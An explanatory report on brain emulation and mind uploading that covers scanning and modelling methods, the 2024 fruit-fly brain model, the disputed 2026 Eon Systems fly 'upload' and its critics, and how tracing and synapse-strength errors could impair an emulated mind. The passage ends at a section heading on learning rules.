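# The First Mind Uploads: What They Could Do, How They Might Be Impaired, and When Uploading Would Be Worthwhile

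## What a brain emulation is and how one would be made

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain that reproduces the brain's internal causal workings as well as its outward behaviour. Uploading means making an emulation of a person's brain with the aim that the person, or someone just like them, lives on in it. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but researchers have built partial models of the nervous systems of worms, fish and flies. Any claim about a human emulation is a projection from that work, from doctors' observations of patients, or from philosophical argument.

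Suppose a laboratory switches on the first human emulation. The original (the biological person whose brain the laboratory scanned) is dead, because the most practical way of scanning a brain takes it apart. The people in the room will want to know whether the emulation can talk, remember its childhood, learn something new or hold down a job. They will also want to know what is wrong with it, since a first attempt at copying tens of billions of cells will probably contain errors, and whether those faults are bad for anyone. They may also ask whether the original should have volunteered at all. Many of the answers depend on what the laboratory copied and in how much detail.

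This report uses three terms from neuroscience. A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells and typically sends out a brief electrical pulse (a spike) when those signals push it past a threshold. A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. A connectome is a map of a nervous system's neurons and the connections between them.

### Emulation and simulation

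The current meaning of "emulation" comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, which grew out of a workshop at Oxford in May 2007. They borrowed the word from computer science, where one machine emulates another by reproducing its low-level functions in software. In their usage a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics its internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description. They also give a formal version. Let a system have a state x that changes from moment to moment by a rule f, under inputs I, and let a second rule g turn the state into outputs O:

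x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with its own state X and rules F and G simulates the system if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the system if F is also the same rule as f once the model's states are matched one-to-one with the system's. This second condition excludes models whose outputs match only because someone chose G to make them match.

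A brain probably can't be emulated under the strict definition. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until prediction fails, and even a network of three neurons can be chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's normal noise. An emulation that met this standard would soon have different thoughts from the original brain, but ones the original might have had.

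*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a technical survey of the field, contrasts an emulation with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can pick up the writer's style and opinions, but if a relative asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up a plausible one. An emulation would retrieve the memory from the copied trace or report that there is none. The diary holds too little information to determine the brain that wrote it. Fluent talk in the right voice is therefore weak evidence that a copy has worked.

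### From preserved brain to running model

Technicians first preserve the brain, either by freezing it or by fixing it with chemicals that hold its structure in place, and then cut it into pieces small enough to image. For electron microscopy, the usual method, the slices are about 30 to 100 nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). They have to be this thin because the thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are only about 50 nanometres across. Specialists generally ask for image elements of 10 to 20 nanometres. Electron microscopy shows the shape of the tissue very well but shows almost nothing of its chemistry. A newer technique, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel until light microscopes can resolve the synapses, and it preserves labels that mark particular proteins.

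Software then reconstructs the tissue by aligning the images, following each neuron through the stack and marking the synapses. At 20-nanometre spacing, one millimetre of axon runs through 50,000 images. A mistake in any of them can cut the fibre short or join it to the wrong cell, so people have to proofread the result. By September 2025, the largest piece of human brain imaged this way was about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, roughly 0.00007% of the whole brain. The software found some 16,000 cells in it. Expert reviewers needed more than three and a half hours per neuron to correct the remaining errors, and the first release contained 104 proofread cells. Zanichelli and colleagues report that correction software has since become much faster, and cite a preprint that claims an 84-fold gain, but the images of a complete human brain would still fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (2 to 2.8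 billion terabytes).

To turn a wiring map into a working emulation, modellers must decide how each neuron in it should behave. The leaky integrate-and-fire model needs the least computation. In this model, incoming signals add charge to the cell, the charge gradually leaks away, and the cell spikes and resets if the charge reaches a threshold. Hodgkin–Huxley models reproduce the shape of a spike by calculating the flow of sodium and potassium through channels in the cell's membrane. Compartment models also divide the cell's branches into segments, each with its own channels, because some of a neuron's processing happens in the branches. Modellers must also choose how to represent synapses. They can give each one a fixed strength, let the strength vary over seconds with use, or add the slower changes that underlie learning. An emulation without the slower changes could not form new lasting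 memories, however good the scan.

Each of these models has parameters, such as thresholds, channel densities and synaptic strengths, and setting them may be the hardest step. In a small animal, researchers can record the activity of many neurons while it is alive, then scan the same animal and tune the model until it reproduces the recordings. In people, electrodes record thousands of neurons at best, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible. Researchers would therefore have to infer most of a human emulation's parameters from the brain's structure, using rules learned in animals. Encouragingly, Holler and colleagues found that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength, but the general problem of inferring function from structure remains unsolved. Different sets of parameters can also produce the same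 output, so a good fit does not prove that the model has the right mechanism.

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who attended the 2007 workshop, thought the resulting report had neglected this problem. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, he said it was not a true roadmap because it dealt almost entirely with acquiring structure and did not explicitly address system identification, which means working out what a piece of tissue does from its input and output signals. This criticism is a little harsh, since Sandberg and Bostrom do list deducing function from scans among their milestones and main uncertainties, but his judgement about where the difficulty lies has held up well.

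Finally, Sandberg and Bostrom describe three linked programs for running the model. The brain emulator sends out motor signals, a body simulator turns them into movement and sends back sensations and some internal states, such as glucose level, and an environment simulator supplies a world for the body to act in. A robot could replace the simulated body and world. The emulation would start without the original brain's ongoing activity, because a scan of fixed tissue captures only structure. It would therefore probably not remember the time just before the scan. Sandberg and Bostrom expect nothing worse, because people whose brain activity temporarily stopped when they nearly drowned in cold water have recovered with their personalities intact.

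### How much detail is enough

Brain emulation assumes that, below some level of detail, simpler rules can replace the brain's finer workings without changing what the brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Some physical systems have this property. An engineer can predict the growth and decay of a laser's modes without following its atoms, and a programmer can emulate an old computer by its bits while ignoring the currents in its circuits. Turbulent fluids lack it, because predicting their large-scale motion requires simulating the small-scale motion too. In the brain, the right level might be the synapse, with a short rule for signal and strength replacing the detailed chemistry. It might also be lower, where concentrations of a substance could replace its individual molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom think it less likely that whole columns of cortical cells could serve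 as the smallest unit.

If no such level exists, whole brain emulation is infeasible, because a model at any given scale would miss influences from smaller scales and could not reproduce the causes of the brain's behaviour. Houweling and Brecht showed in 2008 that stimulating individual neurons can influence a decision about a sensation, so very small disturbances sometimes grow into differences in behaviour. This is evidence against models that average over groups of neurons, but it leaves open whether a simple rule could summarise what goes on inside each neuron.

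Sandberg and Bostrom propose testing the assumption of scale separation by emulating a well-understood part of the nervous system, such as the retina, at several levels of detail and comparing each version with the real tissue. An emulation needs to predict only the functions that matter for computation, not every detail. If it succeeds, the scales separate at that level of detail or above it, at least in the part tested. Success in the retina would not automatically carry over to the parts of the brain that store memories. A failure would be much harder to interpret, because a wrong parameter or an overlooked cell type would look the same as a missing scale separation.

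The workshop participants used a ladder of eleven levels of detail, from high-level modules of information processing down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll, most of them thought a human emulation would need something between levels 4 and 6:

- Level 4, a spiking neural network, represents when each neuron fires and how its synapses change with use.
- Level 5, electrophysiology, adds ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages.
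- Level 6, the metabolome, adds the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters in each part of the cell.

Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought that elements of levels 8 and 9, which track the states and positions of protein complexes, might be necessary at first, although most of a mature emulation could run at level 4 or 5. Researchers cannot know which details are safe to leave out until they have working emulations to experiment on, so Sandberg and Bostrom warn that early emulations may need more detail than later ones. The first human emulation could therefore be the most laborious ever made.

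The poll records the opinions of just over a dozen invited people, at a time when there was almost nothing to test them against. Koene held a looser view in 2014. When Muehlhauser asked whether he accepted scale separation, he answered "Yes-ish". He had a hunch that emulations would mix levels, with spike timing sufficient in many places and more detailed modelling needed in others.

The field has still not settled on a level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues define the goal as a model that matches a brain's internal causal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail", and they regard the choice of level as an open, strictly empirical question. They also distinguish whether a model qualifies as an emulation from how faithful it is to the brain it copies. A "minimal brain emulation" qualifies by meeting a baseline on such dimensions as accurate wiring, variety of cell types, plasticity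 and chemical modulation. Its faithfulness can be established only by measurement.

By their definition, a model counts as a whole brain if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, with about 69 billion in the cerebellum and 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. A model could leave out everything else, including the brainstem and the thalamus, and still qualify with about 99% of the neurons, though no person could stay awake or alive without those regions.

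### What would count as success

Sandberg and Bostrom arrange the possible achievements in a ladder of their own, separate from the levels of detail.

| Level | Name | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the objects at one size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | Scan and parts list joined, so that each object in the brain has a counterpart in the model |
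| 3 | Functional brain emulation | Basic activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep or waking |
| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The full range of human behaviour and learning, but nobody in particular |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity characteristic of one particular brain, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | Ability to fill a social role, such as a job |
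| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the kind the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Continuation of the original person |

An emulation reaches level 5 if its activity is closer to the original brain's than any other brain's activity is, and if most memories and skills survive. A person with a serious brain injury would often meet this standard. An emulation could therefore reach level 5 and be recognisable as a particular person, but still be confused, forgetful or in distress.

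An emulation could meet some parts of level 6 without meeting others. Outsiders judge 6a by performance, and in the limiting case people who knew the original cannot tell from the answers whether they are dealing with the original or the emulation. An emulated accountant who keeps the books correctly meets 6a for that job, but outsiders cannot tell from the books whether it experiences anything. Sandberg and Bostrom note that the levels up to 6a require no strong metaphysical assumptions, whereas 6b assumes that the same mental state can occur in different physical materials. Someone who believes that consciousness requires living tissue could therefore accept the emulated accountant as a colleague but deny that it feels anything. Part 6c concerns personal identity. If a firm ran two copies of the accountant at once, both could do the job, but they could not both be numerically the same person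 as the original, because two people cannot be identical to one.

An emulation might instead be conscious but too impaired to fill any role or even to report its condition, which would be 6b without 6a. A volunteer has more reason to fear this case. Sandberg and Bostrom say it is not obvious how these criteria relate to one another, and they set all three aside as poorly understood and hard to turn into tests. Zanichelli and colleagues also leave out consciousness and the preservation of personality. Neither work offers a measurement that would tell the laboratory whether an emulation was conscious.

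## What the first animal emulations can and cannot do

The closest thing to a tested brain emulation is a model of a fruit fly's brain. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a running model of about 127,400 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections, built from the connectome of one adult female. The connectome came from FlyWire, a project in which scientists and volunteers corrected a software tracing of the whole brain. The model got a surprising amount right, although it falls well short of a minimal brain emulation because it treats every neuron alike and its connections never change.

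### A fly brain that runs on its wiring

Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same leaky integrate-and-fire rule. Each neuron has a voltage v, which drifts back towards a resting level of −52 millivolts, and an input g, which fades quickly:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T,  dg/dt = −g / τ

Here T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. When v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron spikes and resets, and 1.8 milliseconds later it changes the g of every neuron it connects to. The change is 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two cells, and it is positive or negative depending on whether software classified the sending cell's neurotransmitter as excitatory or inhibitory. The researchers could adjust only the 0.275 figure. They took the rest from the connectome or from earlier work on flies, and they did not train the model on any behaviour.

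Every neuron in the model has a baseline firing rate of zero, so none fire without stimulation. The researchers switch on a chosen group and see which others start to fire. They first tested feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats through, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire. Stimulating them on one side of the head had a stronger effect on the MN9 on the opposite side, which fits the way real flies curve the proboscis towards food.

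This result depended on the copied wiring. MN9 responded in all 100 simulations with the real connection strengths, but in only one after the researchers shuffled the strengths at random.

They then tested the model against living flies using optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light. They switched on 106 types of neuron in the brain's feeding region, one type at a time, to see which would make the fly raise its proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would and 95 would not. In the living flies, 10 of the 11 did, and so did 4 of the 95.

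Some of the model's predictions were new. Earlier work had linked the Ir94e taste neurons to an attraction to mild salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed MN9, but only partly when the sugar signal was strong. Live flies behaved the same way. Activating their Ir94e neurons made them less likely to reach for a weak sugar solution but did not stop them from taking one twenty times as concentrated.

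The model also did well on a second circuit, in which touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae make the fly clean its antennae. It predicted that only one of two groups of these neurons would excite a particular grooming neuron, and recordings from live flies agreed. That group connects directly to the grooming neuron with 103 synapses and the other with 78, so the map alone might suggest that both would excite it. In the model, the other group also excites three inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect, but nobody had yet tested this explanation in a fly.

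The team could check 164 predictions in all, and 91% of them were correct. Without the 106-type screen, the figure drops to 84%, which is the fairer measure because 92 of the 106 types caused no proboscis movement in the living fly. A model that always predicted "no movement" would have scored 87% on the screen. The real model scored 95%, and it found 10 of the 14 types that did cause movement.

Two of the model's mistakes show what the wiring leaves out. A cell type named Phantom raises the proboscis in live flies but does nothing in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom works by silencing another inhibitory cell, which can't happen in the model because no inhibitory cells are active to begin with. The model also missed the importance of another type, Usnea, to feeding in live flies. When the researchers disabled a gene that cells need to make neuropeptides (small signalling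 proteins that can act far from the synapse), the effect was the same as silencing Usnea. The model has no neuropeptides. It also has no hunger or other internal state, and it leaves out the gap junctions through which some neurons pass current directly.

### The fly that Eon Systems said it had uploaded

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu now works, released videos of an animated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The Verge, a technology news site, responded with an article titled *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026).

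Eon described the system two days after Andregg's post, in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The system connects the 2024 brain model to a published model of the fly's visual system and to NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints whose shape comes from an X-ray scan of a real fly. Every 15 milliseconds, the program sends sensory input to the brain model, calculates its response and simulates the body's movement for the next 15 milliseconds.

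The team built the links between brain and body by hand. For input, they chose which sensory neurons each virtual event activates. Virtual dust stimulates the antennal touch neurons, and contact with food stimulates the sugar neurons. For output, they used a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the rest of the body. Two types, DNa01 and DNa02, steer the virtual fly, and a third, oDN1, sets its forward speed. Other descending neurons start grooming, and MN9 starts feeding.

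These neurons play roughly those roles in living flies, so the choices had a basis. But nobody has measured how sharply a fly turns for a given firing rate, and Eon Systems concedes that such mappings were "somewhat arbitrarily chosen by hand". Separate controllers, already trained to imitate walking flies, turn each of the brain model's commands into leg movements. The visual model feeds activity into the brain model, but the company calls this "decorative" for now because it has little effect on what the simulated fly does.

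In a living fly, the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, does much of the work that Eon gave to the controllers. A team led by researchers at Harvard and Princeton published a connectome of a fly's brain and nerve cord in June 2026. According to Business News This Week's *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and ‘Spinal Cord’*, they found that circuits near the relevant body parts, rather than a central hub in the brain, control many behaviours. A fly without a nerve cord therefore lacks circuits that control its behaviour, as well as the connection between its brain and body.

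Andregg mentioned "91% behavior accuracy" in his thread accompanying the videos, and his cofounder Alexander Wissner-Gross wrote in an announcement, quoted in Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload*, that the 2024 model predicted motor behaviour "at 95% accuracy". The 91% matches the share of the 164 predictions that held in 2024. The 95% probably comes from the proboscis screen, where 101 of 106 answers were right. If so, both figures describe a model with no body, and mostly measure its predictions about single types of neuron. Eon's post gives no score for how closely the walking, grooming animal in the video resembles a living fly.

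The neuroscientists The Verge interviewed complained about this gap. Shahab Bakhtiari of the University of Montreal said the post came late and was still not enough to validate the claims. He wanted a technical report that would let others reproduce the work. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, wanted the behaviour compared with real data on clearly defined measures, and noted that "the fly does not fly". He did not believe the claim that this was a real uploaded animal. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon said Eon was "not even close" to capturing the full brain, because the map shows connections without neurotransmitters or connection strengths. That goes a little too far, since the 2024 model does use predicted neurotransmitters and treats the number of synapses as a stand-in for strength, but he is right that both are estimates.

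*No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* adds that the virtual animal combines wiring, body and other data from several flies, so it is hard to say which fly Eon uploaded. When the reporter put the criticisms to Andregg, he stood by his claim but conceded that the system "isn't a perfect replica". He regards uploading as a matter of degree and called this a minimum viable product. He also said that his group thinks the fly is conscious in a limited sense, which is a separate claim. In its own post, the company is more careful than its chief executive. It describes the fly as a research and demonstration platform, and warns against treating it as proof that structure alone can recover a fly's whole range of behaviour.

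About two weeks after the announcement, researchers released a preprint called *The digital sphinx*, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports. They connected a model of a nematode worm's wiring to a simulated fly's body through an adjustable network, then trained that network by trial and error until the body walked like a fly. Nematodes have no legs, so the instructions for walking on six legs must have come from the training. The comparison is slightly unfair to Eon, which chose output neurons with known roles and did not train a network to find whatever signals worked. But it does show that lifelike movement reveals little about the brain behind it. Scientists at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia had already made a virtual fly that walks and flies realistically. An artificial network trained on the movements of real flies controls it,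 as Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* explains.

A better test would repeat the shuffling experiment with the body attached. If the fly still found its food with its wiring shuffled, that would suggest the controllers and the hand-built links were producing the behavior. Eon's post does not report such a test.

### The complete male fly, and the games

The wiring data have improved since then. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published on 3 September 2026, maps an entire male nervous system, brain and nerve cord together. The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), reports 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types. With this map a modeller can follow a signal from the sense organs through the brain and down to the motor neurons of the legs, the stretch that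 Eon had filled with trained controllers. The map does not record how strongly each cell responds or how its connections change with experience.

Within days, hobbyists had connected the map to video games. The developer Evan Smith put a fly into Minecraft. ASCII.jp's *マイクラのハエに“本物の脳”を再現 16万6700ニューロンの神経接続図で動く「NeuroCraft Fly」* reports that the fly responds to six kinds of event, including food, light, an attack and an approaching player. These events stimulate the model's neurons, activity spreads through the copied wiring, and the program uses signals that Smith selected to choose a ready-made movement. The connectome therefore influences the choice, but Smith supplied the movements and the rules for choosing between them. ASCII.jp notes that the project does not reproduce a fly's natural physiology or behaviour.

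Alex Wormuth, a software engineer, made an emulated fly play the shooting game Doom. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, and a mapping Wormuth created turns the resulting activity into button presses. Both the input and the output mappings are artificial, because fly eyes did not evolve to interpret Doom and flies have no natural action for firing a gun. Another programmer's emulated fly repeatedly steers Mario into a wall.

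Wormuth also tried to get his fly to learn by stimulating its dopamine neurons as a reward or punishment. He told The New York Times, in an article that Business Standard ran as *From dancing to playing poker* (2026), that the fly had killed an enemy but that he didn't think it had learned that it needed to. His doubt is reasonable, because dopamine helps change the strength of synapses in a living fly, but a wiring map doesn't specify how large those changes should be or when they should happen. Anyone who wants the model to learn has to write that rule. In the same article, Mark Unthank, another developer, says that his fly parallel parked a car after hundreds of failed attempts, and that he programmed it to use the indicators.

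These demonstrations show that a home programmer can now run a whole insect nervous system and get some output from it. They are poor evidence about flies, because a person chose what each input and output would mean. Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, suggests that they show the map is useful in the real world. Nelson Spruston, who helps to run Janelia, was delighted by the games but said the map's aim was to learn how a fly's brain produces movement, since everyone already knows that it does.

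### Worms, fish and mice

Researchers have different combinations of wiring data and activity recordings for other animals. The table shows what they had as of September 2025. Its neuron counts come from the website of the 2025 survey, State of Brain Emulation Report's *Research Report* (2025), and the rest comes from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Largest activity recordings | What models reproduce |
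|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Complete, from about ten individuals | About half the neurons | Crawling and simple responses to the senses |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | About 80% of the brain | Holding the eyes steady, swimming along with a moving scene |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Tens of thousands of neurons | Feeding and grooming responses |
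| Mouse | About 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons, all in the cortex | Activity in patches of cortex |

The worm should be relatively easy to emulate, since biologists have named each of its few neurons and first mapped its wiring in 1986. Yet Zanichelli and colleagues found no recording that covers 90% of its neurons. One of the largest sets of recordings covers about 60 freely moving worms, with about 150 neurons recorded per worm for 16 minutes at fewer than two images a second. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, simulates the worm down to its ion channels and can make it crawl. But biologists have measured only a few of those channels directly, so the project borrowed many values from other species. Its model also sends information only from the nerves to the body, so the simulated worm gets no sensory feedback from its movements. A newer model,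 BAAIWorm, includes this feedback and moves in a realistic zigzag.

Living worms can learn to approach smells that they associate with food, and matching that ability remains a goal for OpenWorm. Chemical signals are another gap. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, and researchers have matched 461 pairs of peptide and receptor. Randi and colleagues stimulated individual neurons and measured the response across 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because some of them travelled outside the synapses. Even a perfect wiring map would therefore not fully show how a worm's neurons influence one another.

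Some researchers skip the biology and fit artificial networks to recorded activity. Simeon and colleagues did this with data from 284 worms. Their networks could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead, without any link to what the worm was sensing or doing.

The larval zebrafish is nearly transparent, so researchers can record activity in most of its brain with a microscope. They have used these recordings to model circuits for eye control, and a simulated fish swims along with moving scenery as a real one does. But the recordings usually track calcium, which changes more slowly than neurons fire, and they last from minutes to hours while the fish's head is held still. The map of the brain's wiring wasn't finished in 2025, so modellers could not yet combine the whole brain's structure with its activity.

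The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons, and people have proofread only a small fraction of those. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of the brain. Existing models cover individual regions, often with connections that an algorithm filled in. Eon wants to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years of its fly announcement. *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* calls that timeline "ambitious", which is an understatement given how little of the brain has been mapped and proofread.

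Computing power is no longer the main obstacle. According to the survey's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the main obstacle is a shortage of good experimental data. Zanichelli and colleagues also scored past simulations on ten aspects of realism, and some aspects were missing from every simulation. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* similarly finds that no existing model includes all of wiring, neural activity, hormones and non-neuronal cells, and changes in the wiring with experience.

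### From flies to people

The models do best on quick, inborn responses that vary little between animals, such as extending the proboscis when sugar touches the mouth or brushing dust off an antenna. A good wiring map and very crude model neurons can reproduce much of this behaviour. This is encouraging for brain emulation because it suggests that modellers can ignore the detailed chemistry of ion channels in at least some circuits and still get the behaviour roughly right.

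The first animal emulations mostly lack learning and internal state. A living fly's response to sugar depends on whether it is hungry, but the 2024 model responds the same way however much it has "eaten". The model doesn't reach level 3 of Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder, which requires basic activity such as sleep or waking, because it is inactive without a stimulus.

Researchers have hardly tested whether an emulation captures what is unique to an individual animal. The scanned fly was dead long before the experiments began, so Shiu and colleagues checked its model against other flies. The predictions held because feeding circuits are much alike from fly to fly. The 84% figure is therefore evidence about fruit flies in general, and the model may or may not have captured anything unique to the scanned fly. The first worm connectome could not have answered this question either, because its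 makers combined data from several worms. None of the models described here has recovered a memory that the scanned animal had formed.

Someone who wants to survive as an emulation presumably cares more about their memories, moods and character than about their reflexes, and the animal models lack the things that memories, moods and character depend on. A human brain also has about half a million times as many neurons as the male fly's nervous system, which makes a comparison with humans even harder. Small errors that don't disrupt a one-second reflex could build up over a conversation or a day's work, although nobody has measured this.

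Failures in the worm don't reliably predict failures in humans either. Most worm neurons seem to communicate with graded signals rather than spikes, so a method that fails in the worm might still work in human cortex, where neurons do spike. Worm emulations also fall short partly for lack of recordings, which better microscopes may supply. A human emulation could not count on getting such recordings and would have to rely on rules learned in animals.

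A human emulation built with only the ingredients of the 2024 fly model might blink when something touched its eye, but it would not think between touches and could not remember them.

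## How errors in the copy become mental impairments

The first human emulation will probably contain much more than the 2024 fly model does, but some of what it contains will be wrong. Nobody has seen what such faults would do to a mind. The best evidence comes from patients with damaged brains and from animals whose brains researchers have altered. A stroke or surgery usually destroys tissue in one place, but a wrong rule for one type of synapse affects every synapse of that type. Drugs are often a closer parallel than injuries, because a drug acts wherever its target is present.

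An error that affects a whole emulation may impair only some of its abilities. *Hypometabolism induces silent memory engrams via hyperpolarization-disrupted replay-mediated consolidation*, a preprint, describes a computer model of the hippocampus, which forms memories of events, and two regions connected to it. When the simulated cells had less energy, the network could still record a frightening experience, but it stopped replaying the experience afterwards, which helps make a memory last. The usual cue then failed to bring the memory back. An engineer who saw this symptom in an emulation might wrongly assume that the error was confined to the memory circuits.

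### Lost and false connections

Errors in tracing neurons can remove real connections from the copy or add false ones. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) argues that lost connections could erase or distort memories, because memories probably depend on the pattern of synapses. The emulation would then have retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before an injury.

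Retrograde amnesia after a head injury tends to be worst for recent events, and experiments on mice suggest why. According to Stanford News' *Brain connections last as long as the memories they store*, a mouse forgets a maze or a new cage-mate if surgery disrupts its hippocampus within about a month of learning. After that, the memory survives because it depends on the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Local damage can therefore erase memories of the past week while leaving childhood memories intact. Tracing errors scattered over the whole brain would not follow this pattern and might degrade old and new memories alike.

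False connections have no good clinical parallel, since injuries mostly remove connections. One false synapse among thousands would probably do little, but software that fuses two axons gives each cell the other's outputs as well as its own. The result might loosely resemble synaesthesia, in which a sound may evoke a colour, and which some researchers attribute to extra wiring between brain areas. But people with synaesthesia have usually had it since childhood and live with it comfortably, whereas an emulation would wake up with connections that the original brain never had.

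Suppose that a brain has 10^15 connections, which is towards the top of the usual estimates, and that the copy gets 99% of them right. Ten trillion (10^13) would then be wrong, but that number alone doesn't determine how impaired the copy would be. With 86 billion neurons, each would have about 11,600 connections on average, about 116 of them wrong. Suppose those 116 are simply missing, at random, and that all connections are equally strong. When 1,000 of a neuron's inputs should be active at once, about 10 would be missing, give or take 3. The neuron's total input would fall by about 1%, which is probably less than it normally varies from moment to moment.

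A much worse copy could have the same accuracy. If the software loses whole cells, a 1% error could mean 860 million disconnected neurons and perfect wiring everywhere else. The locus coeruleus, a cluster in the brainstem that supplies much of the brain's noradrenaline and helps keep people awake and alert, has only tens of thousands of neurons. A copy could lose all of it with hardly any effect on its overall accuracy.

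The outcome also depends on how many connections a memory can lose and still be recalled. If recall needed all of 100 particular connections, and each had a 99% chance of being intact, only about 37% of memories would survive (0.99^100). If recall could tolerate losing half of the 100, practically all memories would survive. Nobody knows where human memories fall between these extremes. *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus* (Uytiepo et al., 2025) found that the synapses enlarged by learning were in restricted places, which suggests that some connections matter far more than others to a given memory.

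More proofreading would remove more errors, but Zanichelli and colleagues identify automated proofreading as the main obstacle to cheaper wiring maps. Linssen and Koene expect diminishing gains from running reconstruction software for longer. Whoever builds the first emulation will have to stop correcting errors without knowing which of the remaining ones matter.

### Wrong connection strengths

In mice, connections that are in the right place but too weak can leave a memory in the brain that the animal can't recall on its own. Ryan, Roy and colleagues (2015), in *Engram Cells Retain Memory Under Retrograde Amnesia*, labelled the neurons that were active while mice learned to fear a cage. Shortly after training, they gave the mice a drug that stops synapses from strengthening, and the mice no longer showed fear of the cage. The Scientist reports that the fear returned when the researchers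 reactivated the labelled cells.

An engram is the physical trace of a memory, and neuroscientists call it silent when natural cues can't trigger recall. According to *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a review of research on part of the hippocampus, silent engrams keep their pattern of connections, but their synapses are too weak for natural recall. Strengthening the right synapses can make them work again.

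An emulation might be unable to recall a lifetime of memories that the scan had captured if its makers misjudged how a synapse's size relates to its strength. If asked about its wedding, it would say it remembered nothing. Its makers could not tell from that answer whether the scan had missed the memory or the model had made it too faint to recall, and only the second fault might be repairable.

Some memories may be partly lost. The Asia Business Daily's *IBS Identifies Synaptic Strengthening Between Engram Cells* describes experiments by Bongkyun Kang's team at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science. Learning increased the number and size of synapses between engram cells. When the team blocked protein synthesis once, the synapses grew less, but part of the increase in number remained. Natural recall weakened, although artificial recall was still possible. *Comprehensive protein synthesis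 inhibition impairs natural and artificial memory recall* cites an experiment in which blocking protein synthesis for six hours abolished artificial recall as well.

Random mistakes in strength tend to cancel out. If a neuron has 10,000 equal connections and each is off by a random 10% or so, their total is typically off by only about 0.1%. Systematic mistakes don't cancel. Consider a population of neurons that excites itself with strength 2.0 and inhibits itself with strength 1.5. Once its activity r has settled, r equals the outside input I plus the feedback:

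r = I + 2.0r − 1.5r, so r = I / (1 − 2.0 + 1.5) = 2I

Now suppose the modellers have made all the inhibitory connections 10% too weak. The inhibition is 1.35 instead of 1.5, and r rises to about 2.9I, an increase of 43%. If the inhibition is one third too weak, its strength is 1.0 and the denominator is zero. The activity then has no steady level and keeps growing for as long as the input lasts. In a more realistic network, it would grow until the cells were firing as fast as they could.

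The clinical counterpart is an epileptic seizure. Drugs that block the brain's main inhibitory transmitter can provoke seizures, and they are a fair parallel because they act throughout the brain. If inhibition were instead one third too strong, the population's activity would be half what it should be. Many sedatives work by boosting inhibition, so an emulation with this fault might seem drowsy or slow.

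The balance between the two strengths matters more than the accuracy of either. If excitation and inhibition were both 10% too weak, r would be about 1.8I, which is only 9% too low. But modellers may have to estimate the two strengths from different evidence, so the errors may not match.

Most epileptic seizures end by themselves within a few minutes, probably in part because intense firing changes the concentrations of ions and other chemicals around the cells. A simple spiking model leaves out those changes, so a seizure in it might never stop by itself, though its operators could pause the program and turn up the inhibition. The example also leaves out the slow adjustments by which living neurons keep their own activity within bounds. An emulation that included these might correct a modest error itself.

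### Missing rules for learning

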